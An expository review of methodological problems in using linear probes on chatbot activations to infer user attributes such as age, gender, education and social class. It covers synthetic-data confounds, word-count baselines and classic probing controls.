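# Validity Problems in Probing Language Models for User Attributes

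## What is a probe for user attributes, and what is it taken to show?

A probe is a simple classifier, usually a linear one, that researchers train to predict a label from a neural network's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to work from 2015, when researchers trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. More recently, researchers have trained probes on chatbots' activations to predict user attributes, which are properties of the person talking to the model. These probes can predict age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, in some studies with more than 90 percent accuracy. Researchers have concluded that the chatbot forms a user model, an internal representation of the user that affects its replies.

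If that is right, a chatbot that has silently classified someone as poor, or as a child, may give that person different advice, and neither the user nor an outside auditor would see why. But a probe's accuracy does not by itself show that the chatbot classifies users this way. Understanding how much it does show requires knowing what a probe does.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns every token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, at the end of which it predicts the next token. Most of today's chatbots run on transformers, an architecture in which each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer makes two additions. Its attention part brings in information from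 earlier positions in the text, and its multilayer perceptron, a small network inside the layer, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying model internals, give an equation for the update that amounts to this (it leaves out a rescaling step):

stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + perceptron output

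The residual stream at any point therefore equals the token's initial vector plus everything the layers so far have added to it. The vector at the last token of a message can carry information about the whole conversation, because attention can gather it from earlier tokens. Earlier content also stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so the same vector can contain both traces of particular words and whatever the model has computed from them.

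### The probe

Llama-2-Chat-13B, the model in the study described below, has 40 layers and a residual stream of 5,120 numbers at every token position. A linear probe for the class "older adult" takes the numbers h₁, h₂, … hₙ at one chosen layer and position, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

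The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a sum of 3 gives about 0.95, and a sum of −3 gives about 0.05. Training sets the weights w and the offset b so that p is high for conversations labeled "older adult" and low for all others. The language model does not change. When an attribute has more than two classes, researchers train one probe per class against the rest (for example, child against everyone else) and take the class with the highest p as the prediction.

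A probe has thousands of weights, so it can fit a training set of a few thousand conversations almost regardless of their labels, and its accuracy on those conversations means little. Researchers instead score it on held-out conversations, which it was not trained on. A good held-out score rules out plain memorization but not a confound, which is something that varies with the label and could produce the probe's score by itself. For example, if older adults mention their grandchildren in both the training and held-out conversations, a probe that relies on the word "grandchildren" will still score well.

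Using a linear probe is a partial safeguard, because a more powerful probe could compute the attribute itself instead of reading it from the language model. Belinkov describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who gave probes randomized labels that only memorization could reproduce. Linear probes tended to do much better on the real labels than on the random ones. For nonlinear probes the difference tended to be small, which suggests that a good part of their accuracy came from the probe. So when a linear probe succeeds, the information was probably in the language model in a fairly accessible form.

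The probe's output doesn't show what form the information takes. Because the residual stream is a sum, the probe's weighted sum splits exactly into one part for the initial token vector and one for each addition a layer makes, and the output depends only on the total. A high total could come from a layer that estimates the user's age, or from many small contributions that each mark the presence of a word.

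### The study that set the pattern

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes of this kind on Llama-2-Chat-13B, a chatbot model from Meta whose weights anyone can download. Because they had few real conversations with known user attributes, they used 13,900 synthetic ones in which language models played users with specified attributes. The four attributes were age (child, adolescent, adult, older adult), gender (female, male), education (some schooling, high school, college or beyond) and socioeconomic status (lower, middle, upper). A uniform guess would be right a quarter of the time for age, half for gender, and a third for education and socioeconomic status.

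They trained on 80 percent of the conversations and held out the other 2,780. For each attribute they trained two kinds of probe, which differ in where they are applied.

To train a reading probe, the researchers appended an unfinished remark such as "I think the age of this user is" to the end of the conversation and used the residual stream at its last token. The model predicts the next token, which here should be an age, so the computation at that position should combine whatever in the conversation bears on age. Held-out accuracy for the reading probes ranged from 0.94 to 0.98 across the four attributes.

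The control probe uses activations from the end of the user's own message, with no added sentence, at the point where the model is about to begin its reply. Its accuracy ranged from 0.91 to 0.96. It is named for its use in steering, which means adding a vector to the activations during generation to change the output. The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the space of activations, and the researchers used the control probe's direction for steering. A direction from the point where the reply starts is a more natural choice for this than one from a point where the model is about to name the user's age.

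The two scores come from somewhat different states of the model. The reading probe's 0.94 to 0.98 comes from activations produced after someone adds "I think the age of this user is" to the end of a message. Ordinary users don't write this, and the model may assemble an answer only when it is added. The control probe's scores are slightly lower, but they come from the situation in which the model replies to users, so they are better evidence that a user model forms in normal use.

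Chen and colleagues connected the readings to a dashboard called TalkTuner, which shows users in real time how the system has classified them and lets them change the classification.

Later work has kept much of the design. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek et al., 2025) studied how stereotypes shape a model's replies. It trained probes on short user introductions (1,282 for age, 882 for gender, 1,082 for race and 442 for socioeconomic status), each followed by a nearly identical sentence, and plotted the probes' accuracy at each layer. The design's weaknesses have spread with it, so we should be exact about what a probe's accuracy supports.

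### Four claims behind one accuracy figure

An accuracy of 0.96 often serves as evidence for any of four statements, which differ a great deal in strength:

- **Text claim:** the conversation contains cues to the user's attribute.
- **Activation claim:** the model's activations carry those cues, so that the attribute is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the activations whether or not the model uses the information.
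- **Trait claim:** the model has combined the cues into a trait that it assigns to the user.
- **Use claim:** that trait affects the model's replies.

A user model, as defined at the start, requires both the trait claim and the use claim to be true. One message is enough to show that they can be false even when the text claim and the activation claim are true.

Suppose a 70-year-old retired teacher writes: "The announcer on my transistor radio said to bake it at 350 °F. What is that in Celsius?" The words "transistor radio" are a cue to the writer's age, since older people are more likely than younger people to mention one. The model's activations also carry this cue, because traces of the words remain in the residual stream. If older adults in the probe's training conversations talked about transistor radios, pensions and grandchildren, the probe has positive weights along the directions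 that mark such words. It therefore confidently outputs "older adult" for this message, which happens to be correct.

However, the model may represent only a radio, an oven and a unit conversion, and not that the user is old. The probe would then give the right label without having found a user model. The model's answer, about 177 °C, would be the same if the announcer had been on a podcast.

This made-up example shows only that a probe's accuracy would look the same whether or not the model forms a picture of the writer. It does not show that Llama-2-Chat works as the example describes. It is reasonable to suspect that language models do form something like a picture of the writer, because they are trained to predict text by people of many ages and backgrounds, and inferring who is writing should help with that.

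In a similar example, the Berkman Klein Center (2025) writes in its public description of TalkTuner that the dashboard displays the AI's "assumptions about its user", and that mentioning your transistor radio might put you in "older adult". This is a fair description of what the sliders do, but the accuracy figure doesn't show whether a slider's movement reflects an assumption inside the model or just a word that the probe has learned to weigh.

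#### Text and activations

The activation claim implies the text claim. A model's activations are a function of the text it has received, so they cannot contain more information about the user than the text does. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) cites this as a known consequence of the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal never adds information about its source. If a probe predicts the label from the activations on held-out conversations, then the text must have contained cues to the label. The reverse inference is weaker, but a language model must keep track of the words it receives to perform well, so finding the cues in its activations is not very surprising.

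Held-out accuracies of 0.91 to 0.98 are good evidence for both claims for conversations like those in the study. They would be interesting evidence for something further only if they could not be achieved from the text alone. Garg compared the probes with a classifier that uses only the text and concluded that these accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal representation of the user.

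#### The trait

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers observes that a standard probe picks out a concept, not a proposition. A classifier that separates activations for cat pictures from the rest is evidence that the system represents *cat*, but not yet that it represents *the cat sat on the mat*. For user attributes, the corresponding gap is between the concept *old age* and the proposition *this user is old*. A conversation about nursing homes could strongly activate the concept regardless of the user's age.

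Closing that gap takes some evidence of binding, meaning that the model attaches a property to a particular individual. Chalmers discusses work by Feng and colleagues that tries to provide such evidence in a simpler setting. They trained one probe to pick out names in a passage, another to pick out countries, and a third to determine which name belongs with which country, so that the combined output is a statement such as "Greg lives in Italy". The reading and control probes have no counterpart to the third probe. They output a class, and the researchers attribute it to the user because they know whose label they trained on. If the training conversations seldom mention anyone besides the user, a probe can score very well without the model binding the attribute to anyone.

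#### The use

Even if the model represents the trait and attaches it to the right person, the trait might not affect what the model writes. Belinkov traces this problem to how probes are trained. Researchers train the language model, freeze it, and then train the probe separately on its activations, without involving the task the language model performs. The probe's score measures a correlation between activations and label, so it would stay the same if every later layer ignored the information. Barez and colleagues mention "leftover" information from earlier processing as one way this can happen.

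Experiments on older and smaller models provide evidence that a model can encode information it does not use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, built training sets in which a linguistic property, such as the tense of a verb, had the same value in every example, so tracking it could not help a model with its task. Probes still recovered the property from the trained models' representations. In another test, on fully synthetic data, models encoded a property even when it occurred as random noise. These were sentence-level grammatical properties, not facts about users, and a large chatbot differs from such models in many ways. Still, the result means we can't simply assume that a model encodes only what it uses.

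The opposite mistake is to take a change in the replies as proof that the model represents a trait. If the teacher had asked for music recommendations and received a list of songs from the 1950s, the model might have associated the words "transistor radio" with those songs, with no intermediate step that represented the user's age. The use claim is specifically that the represented trait causes the change in the replies.

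Philosophers of mental representation draw similar distinctions. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) proposes that an internal state represents a feature of the world if it meets four conditions: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behavior related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces the behavior. Behavior is robust if it survives small changes in circumstances. Yetman leaves open whether all four conditions are necessary.

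A probe's accuracy addresses only the condition about information, which is the easiest to meet because, in Yetman's formulation, any mutual information above zero satisfies it. Yetman gives the example of a street map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and also about the ink that was available at the printer's. Someone finding their way with the map uses the information about the streets, not the ink, yet an expert on inks could "decode" the ink from the map with high accuracy. It is an open question whether a model uses the information about user attributes in its residual stream or whether that information is present but unused, like the information about the ink.

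How much this matters depends on what the probe is for. Barez and colleagues say the proper uses of probing include auditing models for encoded sensitive information and suggesting hypotheses for causal experiments. They consider it a misuse to infer from a probe alone that the model uses a property, or to infer from low accuracy that the property is absent, since the probe may be too simple to find it. If the worry is that someone with access to a chatbot's activations could extract users' gender or social class, it matters only whether those attributes can be decoded. A dashboard that presents its readings as the chatbot's view of the user needs evidence of much more than decodability. If a reading is only a count of telltale words, the dashboard gives the user false information about the system.

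### What Chen and colleagues claimed

Chen and colleagues took the strong reading. On the paper's public page, they describe the study as evidence that the model "can infer and store" a user's demographic information, which amounts to the trait claim. They relied on more than accuracy. For the use claim, they cited steering experiments in which the model answered the same request differently after they altered its activations.

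They also acknowledged that they had studied only one model, that their data were synthetic, and that the dashboard was a prototype meant to be "approximately correct". That standard is reasonable for a tool meant to find out how people react to seeing such readings at all, but it is low for a claim about what goes on inside language models in general. Much of the later discussion has nonetheless used the accuracy figures to support the general claim.

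The group's next paper removed one of these limits. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) report linear directions for the same four attributes in several open-weight chatbots. They say the directions correspond to "implicit inferences" about the user, and they call the analysis "delicate" because it involves picking up subtle cues amid confounding variables. They also added a causal mediation analysis, which tests whether the user's cues affect the reply through the internal representation. This addition suggests that they did not consider decodability sufficient evidence. Other researchers have also sought causal evidence. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) presents a method whose stated advantage over conventional probing is that it isolates a state with a testable causal role, and not only information present in the activations.

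The remaining limitation is the data. Chen and colleagues again trained their probes on conversations in which ChatGPT and Llama played the users, citing the scarcity of real user data.

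## What do the labels mean when a model wrote the conversations?

When a language model writes the conversations, each label is the user attribute, such as an age or class, that the researchers told the model to portray. A probe trained on these labels learns to recognize which instruction that model received. Whether the probe also recognizes older or poorer users depends on how closely the generated text resembles what such users write.

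### How the label gets into the text

Chen and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat to write their conversations. The prompts, printed in an appendix, are designed to make the attribute show. One contains the sentence "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender." Some variants invite the generating model to state the user's age, diploma or class outright. If the user says "I'm 72", the chatbot under study only has to retain that statement. Otherwise, because age is the only information the generating model has about the user, it has to convey age through whatever it associates with people that old, such as grandchildren, pensions and trouble with a new phone.

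A woman who asks a chatbot to turn a spreadsheet into a PDF will usually write what a man would write, so real data contain many conversations that are nearly identical but have different gender labels. A model instructed to make the user's gender visible won't generate conversations like these.

The share of conversations that reveal an attribute limits how accurately any method can predict it. If two classes are equally common and a share v of conversations reveals the class, a perfect reader gets all of those right and half of the rest, so the best possible accuracy is v + (1 − v)/2, or (1 + v)/2. If one real conversation in ten revealed the user's gender (an invented figure), no method could exceed an accuracy of 0.55. The reading probe's accuracy of 0.94 for gender means that at least 88 percent of the test conversations contained a usable cue. It seems very unlikely that the share is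 anywhere near as high in ordinary chatbot use.

Writing prompts this way is reasonable, because a probe can't learn from conversations that contain no trace of the attribute, and clear examples are useful for finding a direction to steer with. But the resulting accuracy applies to a population in which nearly all users reveal the attribute.

*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández) points out that the user's attribute is present in these conversations mostly through the stereotypes of the model that wrote them. If the stereotype and the label always coincide, the data cannot show what effect the stereotype has by itself.

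Some later datasets select even more strongly for visible cues. For *IP-Dialog*, a benchmark of whether chatbots adapt to users' unstated traits, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write one exchange per attribute and then judge whether the exchange reflected it. If it did not, GPT-4o revised or replaced the exchange until the attribute was visible. This procedure suits a benchmark that needs solvable items, but it makes the exchanges a biased sample of how people talk, because it removes those in which the user's background doesn't show.

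### What the quality checks covered

Chen and colleagues checked their data by having GPT-4 classify the users in the finished conversations, and it agreed with the assigned labels in 88 to 95 percent of cases. They could not check education this way.

High agreement between GPT-4 and the labels shows that the writer didn't ignore the instruction and that the cue is legible, at least to another language model. But it isn't evidence that real users write like this. Conversations full of caricatures would pass the same test easily, while a realistic dataset would do badly. If most women's messages don't reveal their gender, GPT-4 would agree with the true labels only somewhat more than half the time.

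Peng and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed humans on the *IP-Dialog* tasks. GPT-4o wrote both the conversations and the reference answers, so part of the models' advantage may come from agreeing with GPT-4o's associations about, say, what an elderly person would enjoy.

A model with poor material to draw on can misrepresent a group of users. Chen and colleagues tried to include non-binary users but rightly dropped the class because the generated conversations conflated gender identity with sexual orientation. That error was easy to see. A similar but milder distortion in the "female" or "lower class" conversations would be harder to notice, and it would raise the agreement score if GPT-4 shared the association.

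They also checked for hidden correlations between user attributes, such as whether conversations written to show gender also revealed the user's age, and found rates of 0.0 to 1.3 percent. These low rates make it unlikely that the gender probe is really an age probe. But the check did not cover topics or style. If the children in the dataset mostly asked about homework and the older adults about their health, the rates would still be near zero.

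### The writer's style as a label

Text from different sources is easy to tell apart. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) trained a linear probe on a language model's activations to identify which of seven collections of conversations between people and chatbots each conversation came from. They hid the chatbots' replies and removed telltale markers such as redaction tags. The probe was still right 53 percent of the time, against 14 percent for guessing.

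The obvious explanations account for little of this. In one three-way comparison, lowercasing all text reduced accuracy only from 72.5 to 71.9 percent, while a classifier given only the number of turns and words reached 38.8 percent, just above chance. The researchers also matched pairs of collections on topic, what the user was trying to do, how later turns followed up earlier ones, and length. A classifier could still tell the two apart 75 to 83 percent of the time, where chance is 50. So balancing a dataset on the categories a person would think of does not remove the differences a classifier can detect.

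Simulated users also carry signatures of their training data. Suh and Chang trained versions of the same base model to play the user, each on a different collection. They gave every version the same goals and the same chatbot to talk to, and could still identify which collection a version had learned from at well above chance.

A probe for a user attribute can score above chance just by recognizing which model wrote each conversation, if the models wrote different shares of each class. Suppose GPT-3.5 wrote 70 percent of the "upper class" conversations and 30 percent of the "lower class" ones, and Llama-2-Chat wrote the rest. A probe that recognized only the writer would be right 70 percent of the time. If each model had written the same share of both classes, that probe would be at chance.

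In the data released by Chen and colleagues, Garg counted between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations per attribute, but found none by Llama-2-Chat for education. Because GPT-3.5 wrote the conversations for every education class, its general style can't reveal the label, but the education result depends on that one model's idea of how schooling shows. Both models wrote conversations for the other attributes. Even if each wrote the same share of every class, each would still portray a class in its own way. This is probably why Garg found that word cues learned from GPT-3.5's conversations work less well on Llama-2-Chat's.

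### How model-written users differ from people

Recent studies have directly compared simulated users with real ones. None examined the conversations in Chen and colleagues' dataset, but the studies used newer and mostly stronger models than GPT-3.5.

The most relevant study is *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), in which Liu, Yun and colleagues took 1,000 real chatbot conversations from 16 domains, summarized each user's task, and had several models play a user with the same task. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the prompted models wrote between 309 and 2,102. The models usually made fewer grammatical errors, and they praised the chatbot much more.

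The simulated users also disclosed more about themselves than real users did, especially their relationships, past actions and future plans. Liu and colleagues measured how much real and simulated users differed in the kinds of personal information they revealed, with 0 meaning identical distributions. Models told only to be "a human user" scored 50 to 58, while models given a specific persona to fit the task, such as a newly diagnosed adult with diabetes, scored 78 to 92. Specifying more about the user thus made the disclosures less realistic, which is worrying for assigned labels because they work by specifying the user. Newer models may not solve the problem, since GPT-5.2, the most recent one tested, had the worst score of all when given a persona.

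UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages, came much closer, with a score of 23. The comparison somewhat favors UserLM because some of the real conversations came from a collection it was trained on.

Studies of customer service have found similar differences. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 1 percent of GPT-4o's turns as a customer were short, compared with 29 percent of human turns, and the simulated customers tended to give all the relevant information at the start. *TRACER* (2026) lists reasons simulated customers were judged non-human, including the absence of typos, fillers and unfinished sentences. People asking for a refund or a new password have little reason to talk about themselves, so these results are better evidence about style than about demographic cues.

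How strongly a simulated person's group determines what they say is a separate matter, and here the evidence comes from surveys. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models the demographic profiles of real respondents and compared the models' answers with the real ones. Their measure is η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains:

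η² = variation between groups / total variation

Political views explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks among real respondents and up to about 67 percent among simulated ones. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures were about 10 percent and 60 to 69 percent. The larger models exaggerated the link at least as much as the smallest.

If two equally large groups give answers that follow bell curves of the same width, an η² of 0.015 means a classifier can at best identify a person's group from their answer about 55 percent of the time. With an η² of 0.67, that rises to about 92 percent. These two survey questions are among the more extreme cases, and answering a survey is different from chatting. Still, a model that is told only someone's group and has to make that group visible seems more likely to exaggerate than one answering a question about banks.

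### Designs that separate the label from the stereotype

*Reading Between the Prompts* describes the cleanest alternative. The researchers wrote the user's side from templates and independently varied whether the user stated the attribute and whether the user talked about neutral or stereotyped items. They collected 404 items, including neutral ones such as bread and watching movies, and stereotyped ones such as miso soup (Asian), beer (male) and going to the mall (adolescent). In some of the 14,000 conversations, the stated attribute conflicts with the stereotype, as when a user who has introduced himself as a man asks only about stereotypically female hobbies. The researchers also gave the probe a "no information" class, trained on introductions that mention no attribute, so that it didn't have to assign every user to a group.

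This design gives the label a definite meaning, because the user has stated the attribute, and it makes the effect of a stereotype measurable. But real users don't talk to chatbots in six randomly chosen template sentences about food, drinks, hobbies and teasing friends. The design also depends on a list of stereotypes, and the researchers found no stereotypes about non-binary users on their topics and no character traits free of stereotype. A probe trained on stated attributes may also learn little more than the phrases that state them.

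Other researchers have kept model-written text but made it more varied. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognize conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. When they asked GPT-4o directly for high- and low-stakes examples, the samples relied too much on specific words. They then had it invent situations first and write several messages for each, varying tone, length, language and style. Finally, they used a classifier based only on word counts to find and remove samples dominated by giveaway words such as "minor" or "trivial".

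Much of this would transfer to user attributes, and the filter takes little effort to apply. But McKenzie and colleagues also discarded samples that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous, a step that should not be copied because for users it would again remove everyone whose attribute doesn't show. Even with varied synthetic data, adding as few as 32 real labeled examples from the setting where the probe would run improved the probe significantly.

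*PersonaFactory* (2026) separates topic from style by taking an existing conversation, keeping the request fixed, and rewriting only the user's register and typing habits to fit a persona. If researchers rewrote each request for every class, topic could no longer predict the label, but the style would still be a model's idea of how such a person types.

McKenzie and colleagues also annotated subsets of their test data by hand to check GPT-4o's labels. This works for stakes because they define stakes by what the text indicates, so a careful reader can tell whether a label is right. A user's age, however, is a fact about a person outside the text, and no such person exists when the user is synthetic. Human reviewers can catch contradictions and implausible dialogue, but asking them to guess the attribute only repeats the GPT-4 check with a different reader.

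Self-reported labels avoid this because participants provide their own labels and ask the chatbot whatever they want. Uninformative conversations also stay in the dataset. However, people can misstate their income or education, and volunteers in a study may not write as they do at home. Researchers also have to recruit participants in every class the same way. If the teenagers came from a homework site and the adults from a paid panel, the signatures that Suh and Chang found would return as a confound. Topics will still differ between groups, but because real people's concerns differ. A low score on such data could mean either that the chatbot inferred nothing about the user or that the messages contained nothing to infer from.

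## How much of a probe's score can the wording alone explain?

One way to find out is to train a classifier on the words alone, without a language model, and compare its score with the probe's. In October 2026, Garg did this with the conversations Chen and colleagues had released. The classifier predicted the assigned labels about as well as the probes had.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg proposes reading every probe score against two reference points. The floor is the best score that a chosen set of simple inputs allows, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The gap between them is the headroom. A probe's normalized score U is the share of the headroom that it recovers:

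U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

U is 0 when the probe does no better than the simple inputs and 1 when it captures all the information available in the input.

Comparing raw probe scores across datasets can mislead when the baselines differ, as an example from biology shows. Garg probed scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, for a quantity that depends partly on how thoroughly each cell was sequenced. The probe explained 81 percent of the variation in one dataset and 57 percent in another, but sequencing depth alone explained 60 percent in the first and 13 percent in the second. The ceiling was 97 percent in both, so the probe covered a similar share of the gap between the depth-only score and the ceiling, 57 percent in the first dataset and 52 percent in the second.

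For text, Garg's simple inputs are counts of words and character sequences, and the score of a classifier trained on them is a wording floor. These counts come from the same text that the model receives, so in principle they hold about the same information, but the classifier can use only what it has learned from the probe's training conversations. If the word "Medicare" appears in a test conversation but never in those training conversations, the classifier can't use it. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about Medicare, and a probe on its activations might benefit. A probe score above the floor is therefore evidence that the model has contributed knowledge or computation, though a score at the floor doesn't show whether it has.

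### What the word counter scored

Garg represented each conversation by its n-grams (single words, pairs of adjacent words, and strings of two to four characters). Garg gave more weight to n-grams that were frequent in the conversation and appeared in few others. Garg then trained a linear classifier and several nonlinear ones, chose the best one using a separate set of conversations, and scored it once on the 20 percent held out for testing. The linear classifier did best every time, so the floor comes from a method as simple as the probe.

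| Attribute | Chance | Wording floor (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe | Floor from the user's turns only | Floor when trained on GPT-3.5 text, tested on Llama-2-Chat text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 | no Llama-2-Chat text |
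| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

All four reading probes score within the interval around the wording floor. All four control probes score below the floor, and those for age and education score below the whole interval. A probe can do worse than word counts, even though the model processes every word, because the probe gets only the vector at one token. That vector need not encode every earlier word in a form that a linear probe can find.

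The classifier scored between 0.91 and 0.98 from the user's turns alone, so the cues are in what the simulated user writes. Excluding the chatbot's replies mattered because a language model wrote both sides of each conversation, and the replies could have revealed the label, for example by talking down to a child.

The last column gives the classifier's scores when it is trained on one model's conversations and tested on another's. The scores drop to between 0.76 and 0.90, and Garg concludes that part of the cue is the generating model's style. This is less clear for gender, because a classifier trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's conversations alone reached only 0.77, so gender seems to be less visible in that model's conversations to begin with. The corresponding scores for age and socioeconomic status were 0.93 and 0.97, so the change of model probably lowered the scores for those two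 attributes.

The age results also show how much a classifier can learn from the labels themselves. GPT-4, which had no labels to learn from, matched the assigned age group in 88 percent of conversations, and most of the mismatches were between children and adolescents. The word counter, which was trained on the labels, scored 0.98, presumably because it had learned how these particular writers distinguish children from adolescents. A probe trained on the same labels can learn this too.

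The comparison between the floor and the probe is imperfect. Garg found at least 2,900 conversations per attribute in the released data, while Chen and colleagues report 2,400 for gender, so the test sets can't be identical. Chen and colleagues also report accuracy at the probe's best layer, which they chose using the same conversations they scored it on, and this slightly inflates the result. The finding that the scores are close still holds, but both problems make a lead of one or two points hard to interpret.

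### The gender probe, worked by hand

The gender probe has the largest lead over its floor, 0.94 against 0.92. Nobody knows the best accuracy that these conversations allow, so Garg sets the ceiling to 1. The headroom is then 0.08, and

U = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25

At face value, the probe recovers a quarter of what the wording leaves unexplained (0.27 using Garg's unrounded figures), a modest success for the user model.

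But Chen and colleagues tested the gender probe on only 480 conversations. The probe's accuracy of 0.94 means about 451 correct answers and the floor of 0.92 means about 442, so U depends on a difference of roughly ten conversations. One more correct answer would raise the probe's accuracy by 0.002 and U by 0.026. At this sample size, the margin of error on 0.94 is about ±0.02, which by itself could put U anywhere from about 0 to 0.5. The floor is also uncertain, with an interval from 0.89 to 0.94. U would be 0.45 if the floor were 0.89 and 0 if it were 0.94.

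The best possible accuracy is also uncertain. GPT-4 agreed with the gender labels in only 93 percent of conversations, so some conversations may not show the user's gender clearly to any reader. If we assume a best possible accuracy of 0.96, the headroom halves and U doubles to 0.5.

The education control probe has a U of −1.17, which is meaningless as a share. Garg therefore relies on the raw scores rather than U for user attributes.

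### What would give a user model room to show itself

A chatbot that only carries traces of the user's words forward to the last token could produce the scores in the table, so the published accuracies can't establish that Llama-2-Chat has a user model. They can't rule one out either, because even a perfect user model could beat these floors by only 0.02 to 0.08. And although the words are enough for a word counter, the chatbot may use them differently, inferring old age from a mention of grandchildren as a person would.

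Garg says that a proper test would need data in which the wording does not cue the attribute. Taken literally, that would leave the model nothing to infer the attribute from. The test needs text with cues that a knowledgeable reader can interpret but a simple classifier can't learn from the training set, so that the reader would score high and the classifier low.

Marks and Tegmark's 2023 claim about truth has passed a test like this. They reported that a linear probe can use a language model's activations to tell true statements from false ones, even when it was trained on a different kind of statement. Garg trained the word counter on statements comparing two numbers. It scored 0.97 to 0.99 on other statements of the same kind, so the wording alone could explain a probe's success there. On statements about Spanish–English translations, the word counter scored 0.49, which is chance, while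 the published probes scored 0.97. That gives a U of 0.94, and with a headroom of 0.51, an error of 0.02 in the probe's score would change U by only 0.04. Transfer was worse from statements about cities to their negations, where probes scored 0.75 for one model and 0.37 for a larger one.

Test sets with misleading cues can also help show how much of a probe's score the wording alone explains. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for. On a test set with deliberately deceptive surface cues, the probes were right 79 percent of the time, compared with about 62 percent for classifiers based on n-grams or sentence embeddings.

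The nearest equivalent in Chen and colleagues' data is training on GPT-3.5's conversations and testing on Llama-2-Chat's, which leaves headroom of 0.10 to 0.24. Their published probe scores can't be compared with these lower floors, because the scores come from both models' conversations pooled.

### Does rising accuracy across layers exclude raw text?

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* seems to answer the objection in advance. Its reading probe generally becomes more accurate in deeper layers, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the probe "is not simply picking up information from the raw conversation text". Presumably, they reason that the words are available from the start, so a probe that read only words would do as well in the first layer as in the thirtieth.

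However, the probe reads the residual stream at the last token of the added remark, "is". Before the first layer, the stream there contains only the initial vector for "is", which is the same in every conversation, so a probe can do no better than chance. Information about the earlier words reaches that position only through attention, inside the layers, as *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) notes for a similar probe.

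A model that only copied traces of earlier words to the last position, some in the first layer and more in later ones, would produce the same rise in probe accuracy that Chen and colleagues observed, without inferring anything about the writer. A probe for age would start at chance, improve as traces of age-related words accumulated, and level off once most of them had been copied. Accuracy might level off sooner than in a model that draws inferences, but using that difference would require knowing how many layers Llama-2-Chat takes to collect the words.

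*Reading Between the Prompts* provides a real example of a task that needs hardly any inference. Its probes only had to recognize attributes that users had either stated outright ("I am a 16-year-old") or not mentioned at all, and their accuracy reached 100 percent within the first half of the layers. Even though the answer was in the text, the model needed some layers to move it to where the probe reads.

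Comparing scores across layers is more informative when the probe has access to all the words from the start. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, probed a small Llama model for ten emotions in people's descriptions of situations, averaging the vectors of all tokens instead of using only the last one. Before the first layer, this average is little more than a summary of which words occur, and the probe scored 54.5 percent, almost exactly the same as a classifier based on word counts (54.6). At the eleventh layer it reached 63.6. Unlike Chen and colleagues' probes, which ended at the wording floor, this one ended nine points above it, which is evidence that the layers added something to the words.

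### What the older controls catch

Researchers worried about what probe scores mean long before they probed for user attributes, and they developed several controls. These controls guard against different errors, so a probe can pass one and fail another.

#### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe finds a property in the activations or learns the task by itself. Their main example was labeling each word in a text with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one random tag for all its occurrences, so "cat" might always be tagged as a preposition. A probe can learn such tags only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

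A linear probe on activations from ELMo, an early language model, scored 97.2 percent on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26 points. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network's 97.3 percent is weak evidence about ELMo, because the network could learn almost any assignment of tags to words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that the probe alone explains success on random tags. The activations may also contribute, for instance by making words easy to recognize.

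Unlike words, whole conversations don't recur, so the simplest adaptation is to shuffle the labels among them. But shuffling removes the association between wording and labels along with every other association. Suppose the word "grandchildren" occurs mostly in older adults' conversations. After shuffling, it is about equally common under every label, so a probe that relied on it falls to chance, as does a probe that relied on a real representation of the user's age. Garg's word counter would pass this control easily, scoring 0.98 on the real age labels and about 0.25 on shuffled ones.

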